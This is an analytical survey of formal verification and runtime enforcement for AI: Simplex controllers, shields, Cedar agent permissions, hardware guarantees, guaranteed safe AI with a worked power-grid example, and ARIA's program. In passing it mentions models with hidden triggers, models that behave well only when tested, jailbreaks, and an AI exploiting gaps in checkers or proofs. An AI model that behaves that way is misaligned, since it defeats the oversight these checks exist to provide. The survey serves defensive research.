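Vague terms are another difficulty. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch a formula for Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being, using a predicate called `Injurious`. Someone still has to decide whether it covers a painful injection or bad news. The aircraft program avoids part of this problem by recording only whether a plan risks a violation, not how bad the violation would be. A field with one person in it therefore counts the same as a field with a hundred.

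No list of exceptions is obviously complete. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They acknowledge that nobody has a good test for when a set of rules is sufficient.

People also disagree about what is right. Philosophers often discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Dennis and Fisher point out that people disagree about many such cases, and that small changes in the description change their answers. Without an agreed answer, a verifier has nothing to compare the machine's choice with.

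So it matters who writes the rules. In the general policy for the unmanned aircraft, damage to property ranks as less serious than damage to the aircraft, but in the brake-failure case the order is reversed. The owner of the aircraft and the owner of a house below might prefer different orders, and the proof method works equally well with either.

### Replies to these objections

One reply is to keep the rules modest. Writing a rule about smoke alarms requires no theory of ethics, and people who disagree about trolley problems can agree that a robot should report a fire. This is the strongest argument for SLEEC rules, but it holds only where the relevant events are few and easy to recognize. Even then, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which translates such rules into a form that standard solvers can process, treats an ethical review of the whole system as essential.

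Another reply is that people can inspect written priorities. Anyone who reads the aircraft program can spot the reversed ranks, which would be much harder to find among the weights of a neural network. Reading is not always enough, as the smart home example shows, so Dennis and Fisher also recommend testing the rules on scenarios where people agree on the answer. These tests can expose a bad rule without settling any deep moral question. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night.

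When the people affected have real disagreements, Calinescu and colleagues call for methods that help them negotiate an order of priority. If they can't agree, the project should stop, which the researchers regard as a good outcome. This rule would be a strong safeguard, but a company that has already paid for a robot has an obvious reason to look for participants who are more likely to agree. Formal methods cannot show whether the right people were consulted.

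Values and circumstances can also change after deployment. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) observed that model checkers could not handle such changes in real time. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system could learn its users' priorities, write them as explicit rules and recheck those rules against standard scenarios, raising an alarm if the rules conflict with widely shared ethics. They present this as an idea that has yet to be developed.

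### Language-model agents

Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that uses a language model to help people understand and repair conflicts in the rules. They intend their process for AI agents in general, including a chatbot for remote healthcare that adapts its tone to a patient's culture and disabilities. They propose using the rules first to label training examples as compliant or not, and then to constrain the agent's actions while it runs. But their worked example is the care robot, and they give no results for a language-model agent.

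Some rules should carry over easily, because an agent that acts through software leaves a clear record of its requests. For example:

```
when RefundRequested then AskManager within 10 minutes
    unless amountBelow100 then PayRefund
```

The request and the amount are data that a program can check. A rule about the agent's words is much harder to enforce. The rule "When the patient is distressed, reply gently" has the same form, but a program would have to recognize distress in a message and gentleness in an answer. In practice, another neural network would probably make both judgments, and a proof that the agent follows the rule would not cover that network's mistakes.

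## Enforcing rules around an AI that is not itself verified

A small program placed between the agent and the payment system can enforce the refund rule by checking each request, regardless of how the agent works. If engineers prove that this program blocks every request the rule forbids, the guarantee holds even when the agent is badly trained or an attacker has misled it. The governor for armed drones had the same structure.

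Sorting shows why this can work. Suppose an unverified program sorts a list quickly. A checker tests whether the output is in order and holds the same values as the input. If the output fails, a slower but verified program sorts the original list instead. The combined system always returns a correct result, whoever wrote the fast program. It needs only a protected copy of the list and a time limit, in case the fast program never finishes.

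### A verified controller in reserve

Lui Sha described this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. The architecture has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

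Unlike a badly sorted list, which a computer can discard, a collision can't be undone, so the module has to take over early. Suppose a delivery robot moves at up to 2 meters per second and can slow down by 1 meter per second every second. From full speed it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 meters to stop. If the module checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 meters between checks. The module must therefore take over and brake whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 meters.

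The invariant in the proof is that the robot can still stop in time, which is a stronger condition than not having hit anything yet. The proof assumes that the brakes work, the distance sensor is accurate and the obstacle stands still. If people may walk towards the robot at 1 meter per second, they cover another 2.1 meters before it stops. It then has to start braking when they are 4.3 meters away, so it might hardly move in a busy corridor.

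The module can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. Engineers have since applied the pattern to flight control and spacecraft, according to *GURU* (2026).

### Shields computed from a specification

In a Simplex system, people usually design the fallback and the switching rule by hand. A shield can instead be computed from a temporal-logic specification and a model of the surroundings. Suppose a robot moves on this grid:

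```
       1     2     3     4
a      .     .     .     .
b      .     ice   ice   hole
c      .     .     .     .
```

At each turn the robot can stay or move one cell up, down, left or right. On ice, whatever it tries to do, it may slide one cell to the right instead. The specification is □ ¬(robot in the hole).

The algorithm treats this as a game against an opponent who decides when the robot slides:

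```
W = every cell except the hole
repeat:  remove from W every cell where all moves might lead out of W
until nothing changes
```

The first round removes b3, because any move from there might end in the hole. The second removes b2, because the robot might slide from there to b3. The third removes nothing, because the robot can always stay put on a dry cell. Nine cells remain, and the shield permits only moves that are certain to end in one of them. It therefore blocks a move right from b1, down from a2, a3 or a4, and up from c2, c3 or c4. Stepping onto b2 would not break the rule, and the robot might get off again, but no choice of moves from there would guarantee its safety.

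In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied this method to programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. They proved that the shield enforces the specification and blocks an action only if, according to the model, that action could lead to a violation the shield could not later prevent. For rules about time, the shield tracks the relevant history, such as how long a robot has stood on a bomb.

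They tested shields on four kinds of task:

| Task | Rules | Result with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid | Do not crash; on one grid, do not stay on a bomb for more than two steps | No violations, and learning tended to be faster |
| Car driving round a block | Do not hit a wall | No crashes, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface early without any divers | No violations, and about the same score |
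| Water tank | Do not overflow or run dry; keep each valve setting for three seconds | Learned the best policy much sooner |

In the water tank example, the shield has to account for the water level three seconds ahead. The tank holds 100 liters, and up to 2 liters flow in each second while the valve is open. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 liters, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 liters.

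All of these tests were simulations. On the grids the model was exact, and in Seaquest the shield took its inputs straight from the simulator, so the results do not show how well shields work with poor sensors or a wrong model. The guarantee no longer holds if something happens that the model ruled out. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the model to over-approximate the surroundings, but this can make the shield block too many actions. If any cell of the small grid might be icy, the algorithm removes b1 as well, and a robot in the top row can never reach the bottom row.

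### When the guarantee holds for any AI

Developers often replace AI models, so they would like a guarantee that still holds for the new model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this requires. The AI must have no way to act except through the checker, which an operating-system kernel such as seL4 can help ensure. The checker must also produce a set of permitted actions that is guaranteed to contain no unsafe ones.

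A checker needs more than a high probability of being right about each proposal. If it wrongly passes 5% of unsafe proposals, and its errors are independent, the probability that it passes at least one of ten unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With a guarantee about the whole set, the risk does not depend on the number of proposals. The total risk is then at most the sum, over all steps, of the risk that the set is wrong, plus the risk that the original safety argument for the fallback fails.

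Sensors impose another limit. Suppose a robot may drive over a paper bag but must stop for a cat, and its camera cannot distinguish them. A checker that lets the robot drive on for 90% of bags will also let it drive on for 90% of cats. With a somewhat better camera, the probability of any given observation might differ by up to 0.3 between bags and cats. The checker could then let the robot drive on for as few as 60% of cats. Wan and colleagues prove the general rule:

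```
risk + lost usefulness + δ  ≥  1
```

Here the risk (the chance of permitting something unsafe) is 0.6, the lost usefulness (the chance of refusing something useful) is 0.1, and δ (the largest difference in the probability of any observation) is 0.3. Better sensors can improve this trade-off, but a more capable AI behind the checker cannot.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

Some actions consist of running a program, and then the check can take place beforehand. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula proposed that whoever supplies a program should attach a proof that it obeys the receiver's safety policy. The receiver works out from the program which formula has to be true, then checks that the proof establishes it. Suppose the policy is that a program may read only within the network packet it receives:

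```
if length > 12:  return packet[12]          condition:  length > 12  →  12 < length
else:            return 0
```

The condition is obviously true, so the proof is short. If someone changes the program to read `packet[20]`, the condition becomes length > 12 → 20 < length. This is false for a packet of length 13, so no proof of it can pass the check. The receiver doesn't need to know who wrote the program or whether anyone altered it on the way. A digital signature, by contrast, identifies the supplier but doesn't show what the program does.

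Once the proof passes, the program can run at full speed without further checks. The receiver must still trust the policy, the proof checker and the software that generates the formula to be proved. Writing the proofs used to be the main obstacle, but an untrusted AI could now write both the program and its proof.

### Permissions for AI agents

Most AI agents act by calling tools, such as a payment service or a mail server. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a product that checks every such call at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The surrounding system stops the agent from sending data anywhere else, according to Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*. The rules are in Cedar, the permission language that Amazon's engineers had modeled and tested. With the names simplified, two rules might be:

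```
permit (principal, action == "Refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == "Refund", resource)
when { principal.account == "suspended" };
```

A request passes only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does. The amount comes from the agent's request, but the account's status can come from the customer's login token, which the agent cannot alter.

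In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) list seven properties they proved about a Lean model of Cedar, including that a `forbid` rule always wins and that the order of the rules never matters. The model has 1,673 lines, while the production code, written in Rust, has 15,693. Work on the proofs exposed four bugs. Only random testing links the production code to the model, and it found another 21 bugs.

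Cedar also lets people check the rules they write. The language described in *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) leaves out general loops so that an SMT solver can always settle questions about a set of rules. In the paper's tests, this took 75 milliseconds on average. The solver can find rules that never permit anything, or show what a change does. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited editions. Someone changes the exclusion to "limited editions, if the order exceeds 200 items". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which it didn't before, even though the extra condition looks stricter.

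Cedar evaluates each request separately, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies as a limitation when the order of actions matters. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows a rule that lets an agent sell shares only if someone approved that sale within the previous hour. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools, which use a solver, do not work on rules about the past.

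Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, try to provide both. Their checker, whose core they verified in Lean, records where data came from and how often an agent has used each permission. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. The checker blocks the full report, any other address and a second attempt, even if the first failed.

Widening such a permission can block a task that was previously allowed. Suppose an agent may delete files A and B once each, and the checker tries the permission for B first, then the one for A. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the first permission, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 changes to test a method that certifies changes that keep every intended task possible. It certified all 21 that did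 so and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit to two keeps the original task possible but allows a second report.

The proofs assume that the agent makes one call at a time. They also rely on unverified Python code, on tools that do only what their descriptions say, and on people who label data and approve requests correctly.

### Rules built into chips

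A software checker does little to stop a computer's owner from breaking the rules, because the owner can remove it. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed extending proof-carrying code to hardware. Their "provably compliant" chips would run a program only if it came with a proof that it met a required specification.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed design, commissioned by the British funding agency ARIA. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor", and all data and instructions would pass through that processor. It could sign statements such as "this model took less than a given amount of computation to train" without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run that exceeds a limit.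 If anyone opened the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys and could disable the chip. The chip's owner or a group of states might have the power to change the rules.

This was a design in April 2025, although some of the parts already existed:

| Part | State of development in April 2025 | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee processor | Proposed, with open designs such as OpenTitan as a possible basis | A correct design, which proof could help to establish |
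| Encryption and signatures | Available in some AI chips, with limits on work shared between chips | Cryptography and secret keys |
| Enclosure | Still to be developed; early versions might use seals and cameras | Physical resistance to tampering |
| Rules about training and use | Still to be developed | Accurate measurement and a good specification |

Formal methods could contribute a lot to the first row. OpenTitan uses the Ibex processor, for which researchers have already proved a leakage contract. Cryptography relies on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard, but nobody has proved this. Confidence in an enclosure has to come from inspecting it and trying to break it.

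Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open, so that rival states can examine it, and strong enough to resist attacks by those states. They are confident some version is feasible, but expect that early ones might be less secure and allow only simpler rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore also considers changes to existing equipment, such as using the component that connects a chip to the network as the guarantee processor. Any version would not cover chips that lack the mechanism, and a state that makes its own chips could go back to making them without it.

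### Consequences, combinations and words

All of these checkers evaluate actions, but people mostly care about consequences. A Cedar rule can limit a refund to $500 without establishing whether the customer deserved it. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that searches software for weaknesses. The computation can be the same whether the owner wants to repair or exploit them, so no rule about the computation can distinguish the two uses.

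Permitted actions can also cause harm in combination. A $500 limit per refund does not limit the total refunded, and an agent allowed to read confidential files and to write to customers could reveal secrets without breaking either rule. Dogwood and Agenra can express rules about such combinations, but someone has to anticipate each one. Thirty kinds of action have about a billion combinations, even ignoring order and repetition.

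Checking what an AI says is harder still. The robot on the ice has a short list of safe moves, but nobody has a comparable list of safe sentences, and "send this reply" is the same action whether the reply is helpful or manipulative. If an AI persuades someone to do what the checker forbids, the harm happens even though the checker has worked exactly as proved. Brooker accepts that what agents say matters too, but limits the argument for a box to what they do.

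Stricter rules reduce some of these risks but make the AI less useful. A checker that refuses every action is perfectly safe, but it also prevents the AI from doing any useful work. A common compromise is to ask a person to approve each doubtful action, but AWS warns that people who receive too many requests may tire of examining them.

### Small sets of actions

The best reply to these objections is to restrict what the AI can do until its possible effects are easy to calculate. Brooker suggests limiting a refund agent to one refund per order, for no more than the original price. A shop with 1,000 orders averaging $40 can then lose at most $40,000 in refunds, whatever the agent reads or decides. The agent might still refund every customer for no good reason, but the shop knows the worst case and can decide whether to accept it. The shop could also add a daily limit.

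This works well for agents with one job. A general assistant that browses the web, writes programs and sends messages has far too many possible actions for such a calculation, and removing most of them would defeat its purpose. Permissions that apply to a single task, like the one for Alice's report, keep some of that flexibility because the assistant can have different permissions for its next task. But somebody has to write or approve a new specification each time.

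## Guarantees about what an AI does to the world

The shop in the refund example could calculate its worst case because a refund simply moves money from one account to another. An AI that runs an electricity grid changes frequencies, voltages and the load on every power line, and the results also depend on the weather, the machinery and millions of customers. To prove anything about such effects, engineers need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.

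### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that rely on such a model. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. In these proposals, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate, which other people can audit, that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model. The paper's definition sets a requirement for each part:

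- The specification expresses society's limits on risk, which people should ideally set by collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification, and over-approximates these effects where feasible.

We can write the probabilistic form of the guarantee as:

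```
for every world model M in the admitted set:   P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε
```

The formula handles two kinds of uncertainty. Within each model, chance events have probabilities. The set of models covers what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. Suppose the probability of a violation is one in a million in model A and one in ten in model B. If engineers thought B had a 1% chance of being right, they could take a weighted average and get about 0.001. The formula doesn't use that 1%, so the smallest ε it allows is 0.1. The definition permits either approach, because it accepts a single model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models.

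It also accepts guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system satisfies the specification for all inputs. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation is weaker. Where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an estimate of the bound that approaches the right value with more computation. Whenever the computation stops, the estimate could still be too low by an unknown amount, so "guaranteed" covers some claims that few verification engineers would call guarantees.

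### The case against relying on tests

AI companies currently depend on testers who try to provoke bad behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues object that testers can miss serious faults, and give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could also give a model a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. A model that recognizes when it is being tested could behave well only then.

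Tests can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate, but only for the conditions in which they took place. The paper suggests that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of covering the distance without a failure. By the rule of three, the test gives 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than three failures per million miles. Even that limit could become too low if other drivers got used to automated cars and drove more aggressively around them.

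Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for models but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers calculate approximately and then add a safety margin. Unlike a bridge, an AI might also search for gaps in the calculations.

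A world model can go out of date, just as a test record can. If it includes only polite drivers, a proof based on it doesn't cover aggressive ones. Engineers can over-approximate by allowing the other drivers to do anything their cars physically can, but an automated car that had to be safe against all of that might never be able to drive.

### Keeping an island's grid at 50 hertz

Grid control shows what a full guarantee might look like. In this invented example, an island has ten generators that each supply at most 100 megawatts. Every half hour, an AI proposes which generators to run and how much battery power to hold in reserve. The specification is that the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, never falls below 49.5 hertz during a year.

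When a generator fails, the missing energy at first comes out of the rotating machines that are still connected. They slow down, and the frequency falls at this rate:

```
fall in hertz per second = 50 · P / (2 · E)
```

P is the missing power in megawatts, and E is the energy stored in the remaining machines, in megawatt-seconds. The verifier accepts a schedule only if the batteries hold at least 100 megawatts in reserve and E would be at least 5,000 after any one generator fails. In the worst case, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. If the batteries replace the missing power within 0.6 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.3 hertz in total, so a grid that starts at 49.9 hertz drops to 49.6. Some motors use less power as they slow down, but the calculation can safely leave this out because it would make the frequency fall more slowly.

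On a sunny afternoon, the AI might propose switching off several generators because solar power is cheap. If this would reduce E to 3,000, the frequency could fall by 0.5 hertz, to 49.4 hertz, so the verifier would reject the schedule and a backup would take over.

Two things can still go wrong in the model. The batteries might not respond, or a second generator might fail before operators have restored the reserve. Suppose each generator fails at most once a year on average, the batteries fail to respond at most once in 10,000 calls, and restoring the reserve takes at most ten minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so:

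```
batteries do not respond:      10 × 1/10,000          = 0.0010
second failure too soon:       10 × 9 × 10/525,600    = 0.0017
total                                                 = 0.0027
```

In every admitted world model, the probability of a violation within a year is therefore at most 0.003. This is true whichever AI proposes the schedules, and a more capable AI might save more money within the same limit. But the result depends on all of these assumptions:

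| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The machines still running store at least 5,000 megawatt-seconds | A power station reports a generator as connected when it is not |
| The frequency is at least 49.9 hertz before a failure | Demand jumps shortly beforehand |
| The batteries respond within 0.6 seconds, except once in 10,000 calls | A software update slows all of them |
| Each generator fails at most once a year on average, independently of the others | A storm hits several at once |
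| No single event removes more than 100 megawatts | Thousands of rooftop solar panels switch off together |
| Operators restore the reserve within ten minutes | The control room loses its communications |
| Every command passes through the verifier | An attacker reaches a generator through its maintenance link |

The assumption of independence matters most. If a storm disabled two generators together once in 50 years, that alone would add 0.02 per year, nearly seven times the proved limit. A joint failure of this kind happened in August 2019, when Britain lost power from a gas plant and an offshore wind farm almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. Automatic equipment disconnected about a million customers to save the rest of the grid.

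The specification also allows the controller to keep the frequency up by cutting off a hospital. Engineers would have to add limits on which customers it may disconnect, on voltages, and on the load on each line.

Ammann describes another type of specification, which limits the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. The AI is then not blamed for harm caused by a storm, for example. On a grid, however, doing nothing would soon cause a blackout, so almost any controller would look safe by comparison. The existing control software would be a better baseline, but someone would have to model it too.

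The half-hourly schedule is easy to check because it contains only a few numbers. A neural network that adjusted the grid many times a second would be much harder to verify, and Ammann accepts that a direct proof of stability may be infeasible. An alternative is to train a second network to propose a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is lowest at the desired state and falls whenever the system is anywhere else, like the height of a ball settling in a bowl. If such a function exists, the system must settle down. As with the certificates for probabilities, the training can be unreliable as long as the check on the proposed function is sound.

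### Learning the world model

People wrote the grid's equations by hand. For a larger system, they may want to train a model on data, and small errors can then build up. Suppose a learned model predicts each next state with an error of at most 0.01, and any difference between two states grows by a factor L at every step. After n steps, the prediction can be off by:

```
0.01 · (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)
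```

If L is 1.5, the possible error is 0.13 after five steps, 1.13 after ten and 66 after twenty. If L is 0.9, it never exceeds 0.1. A guarantee based on a learned model can therefore last a long time if the system naturally damps disturbances, but it quickly becomes useless if the system amplifies them.

The limit of 0.01 also has to hold in every state the system could reach, including states missing from the training data. Showing on a test set that the error is usually small isn't enough. If the world model is a large neural network, its size makes it hard to prove a limit on its error, as with verifying any other large network.

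A more promising use of AI is to have it write the model as equations that experts can read. Experts could then correct a single wrong equation, whereas nobody can correct a single error that way in a trained network's weights. Ammann wants a common language for such models, in which people and AI agents could combine differential equations, Markov processes and other kinds of model. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, which most database software came to depend on.

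Even a good model becomes less reliable when an AI uses it to search for the best plan. Suppose the grid model overstates how well batteries work in the cold, so that one accepted schedule in 10,000 is unsafe. An AI that picked an accepted schedule at random would rarely choose an unsafe one. But schedules that rely heavily on batteries are cheap, so an AI that looks for the cheapest accepted schedule could choose an unsafe one every cold night, even if it isn't trying to cause harm. Measurements from the running grid could reveal the mistake, but perhaps only after a failure.

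### "The only path to controllable AGI"

The subtitle of *Provably safe systems* calls such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesize its DNA, spreads the virus with drones and uses other AI systems to publicize the attack on social media. They argue that provably safe infrastructure could stop the attack at every stage. For instance, a DNA synthesizer would not operate without a proof of safety.

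An attacker would have to get past every safeguard, so even an imperfect set could help. But each machine needs a specification, and what a program can check is usually much narrower than what people want:

| Stage | What a program could check | What people want |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | The chip runs only approved programs | No program helps to design a weapon |
| Making the DNA | The order encodes nothing on a list of dangerous proteins | The product cannot cause a disease |
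| Flying the drones | The drone stays out of forbidden areas | The drone releases nothing harmful |
| Spreading the message | Each account belongs to a real person | Nobody manipulates the public |

The argument for relying only on proof is that a sufficiently intelligent AI will find any flaw that exists, so people need proof that there are none. But a proof rules out flaws only in the mathematical model it covers. An AI that could find every remaining bug in the software could also look for a way to overheat the chip, bribe a technician or order a harmful protein that nobody has listed as dangerous. Proof would still be a big advantage because it would leave the AI far fewer places to look for flaws. However, if the AI could exploit any flaw, one false assumption would be enough to defeat the proof.

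The strength of proof as a tool also doesn't mean that every other method must fail. Training an AI not to try to escape, for example, might work without any proof, though nobody has shown that it works reliably.

### What the physical world does to a proof

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which started a long online discussion in 2024, accepts that proofs work well for software. It compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a building. These models are useful, but engineers do not treat them as proofs that the building will stand. Dickson expects guarantees about AI in the physical world to concern, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

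One difficulty is missing data. To predict what a drug will do to a patient, a simulation would need to know the state of the patient's body in far more detail than anyone can measure. Omohundro replied that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical model, and gave a harmonic oscillator as an example. For a weight on a spring, this total energy stays constant:

```
½ · m · v² + ½ · k · x²
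```

Here m is the weight's mass, v its speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. If k is 50 newtons per meter and the energy is at most 1 joule, x cannot exceed 0.2 meters. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing where the weight is or how fast it is moving. The grid calculation also needed only limits, such as a stored energy of at least 5,000.

This reply works for springs and grids, where engineers know which quantities to limit. For many other systems, the only limits anyone can prove are too loose to be useful. For example, an epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, but knowing this doesn't help a laboratory decide whether a DNA sequence is safe.

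Dickson also points out that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. Some supporters of formal methods take comfort from the equations that seem to govern all everyday matter, but nobody can derive the course of a disease from the equations for electrons and nuclei. Scientists use simpler models at each level and test them by experiment, because the approximations between levels rarely come with proved limits on their error. A proof about a disease would need such limits for every approximation from electrons and nuclei up to the disease.

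Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on the property to be proved, as the argument over DNA synthesis shows. Dickson used DNA synthesis as an example of a case where a safety proof would require an impossibly detailed model of biology. One respondent called this a straw man, since supporters had proposed narrower checks. For example, a synthesizer might be required to refuse any order that encodes a protein on a fixed list. A check that compared only DNA letters would be easy to evade, because amino acids have three different DNA codes on average, so a protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 3^300, or 10^143, possible DNA sequences. A program can instead translate each order into proteins and compare those with the list, and engineers could prove that this program is correct.

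Such a check would stop some attacks, and it needs no model of the human body. But a slightly altered protein might not be on the list and still be just as dangerous. Dickson is right about the property "harmless", and the reply is right that weaker properties are still worth proving.

Proofs about physical machines are also hard for other people to rely on. Anyone can recheck a software proof on their own computer, but a proof about a drone is relevant only if the actual drone matches the design. Ammann acknowledges that her own program faces this problem, because people who rely on someone else's proof need a good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. Sealed enclosures and inspections can provide evidence of this, but another proof cannot.

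One reply to all of these objections is that engineers can change the surroundings to fit the model. A metro line with doors along its platforms hardly needs a model of how passengers might wander onto the track. Dickson expects rough approximations over short periods, which also describes the island grid fairly well, since the verifier checks a new schedule every half hour. The result would still be valuable. The objections are much stronger against a guarantee for a general assistant, whose effects depend on how people respond to it. Almost no message is provably safe if the world model lets people respond in any way at all, and someone has to justify any restriction on their responses.

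### A forecast that came true

Omohundro expected AI systems to be able to produce designs quickly and cheaply, along with proofs that the designs are safe, and thought this would be "a game changer for safety". In the same discussion, he cited experts who predicted that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026.

They were right and, if anything, too cautious, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Anthropic's 239 no-crash theorems show. Sceptics who thought the proofs themselves would remain too expensive were wrong.

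But the forecast concerned only one of the obstacles. The no-crash theorems cover nothing in the physical world except an idealized processor. An AI could now probably write the proof for the island grid in minutes, but someone would still have to measure how quickly the batteries respond and work out how often storms disable two generators together.

### ARIA changes course

The British funding agency ARIA set out to test these ideas with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that has run since mid-2024. Its original plan covered tools for writing world models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI systems that could use those tools, and applications. Ammann explains that the program was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. This would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper"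 that keeps its actions within verified limits.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main competition for the machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the program's director at the time and first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary AI development would soon supply many of the abilities the strand was meant to create, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

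The proofs of 2026 bear out this decision. General-purpose models did learn to write long formal proofs without a special British effort.

Dalrymple also proposed a formally verified firewall as a new demonstration, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers. He hoped that AI companies would train their models on such tasks, because a proof checker covers all cases and is therefore harder to cheat than a set of tests. Cheating is still possible, since false proofs got past Lean's kernel the following summer.

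Ammann, who now directs the program, set out its new aims in May 2026. She writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the program will focus on making society more resilient. It will start with cybersecurity, with the hope of moving on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The program is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's two reasons are technical progress and politics, not that world models proved too difficult. Even so, the program has put off the applications that Dickson doubted and begun with software, where a model can match the real system closely. Dalrymple explains that results come faster in information technology and that the need has become urgent. The evidence can't show whether Dickson was too pessimistic until someone builds a gatekeeper for a real grid.

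### Protecting the computers that AI runs on

Supporters of formal methods disagree about what they should verify. The position paper *Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* (2025) counts proving that a trained model satisfies safety properties among the goals, and argues that formal methods justify more trust than benchmarks or searches for bugs. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* calls verifying the learned component a "nonstarter" and recommends protecting infrastructure instead. It describes a verified module as one solid layer in a defense that still has holes elsewhere, because a proof shows only that the module meets its specification.

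The results so far fit the second view better. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, whereas AI has already helped verify widely used software.

ARIA now funds one project that takes this approach. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes the project, Keystone, which uses AI to build verified software for running language models and involves researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL and elsewhere. Many customers' questions pass through the same graphics processor, so a fault could reveal one customer's data to another or stop the service for everyone. Isolation between customers is a form of noninterference, which engineers know how to specify. A proof of isolation would hold regardless of what the language model writes, so it could not prevent the model from giving a customer dangerous advice.

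ARIA argues in its call for such projects that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". This is reasonable for proofs, because separate software checks them, but less convincing for specifications and world models, which AI will increasingly help to write. Ammann says it is unclear how much the program can gain from AI if future systems are unreliable or badly aligned, and whether people should assume that leading models will remain steerable through 2030.

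In the grid example, an AI that drafted the world model could enter a battery delay of 0.3 seconds instead of 0.6. The minimum stored energy needed to limit the frequency drop to 0.3 hertz would then be calculated as 2,500 megawatt-seconds instead of 5,000. A verifier that used this lower minimum would accept the sunny-afternoon schedule, and every step of the proof would be valid. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to notice one wrong number in what might be thousands of pages. Ammann wants tools that draw reviewers' attention to such hidden assumptions, but here the reviewer would also need a measurement of the batteries' actual delay.
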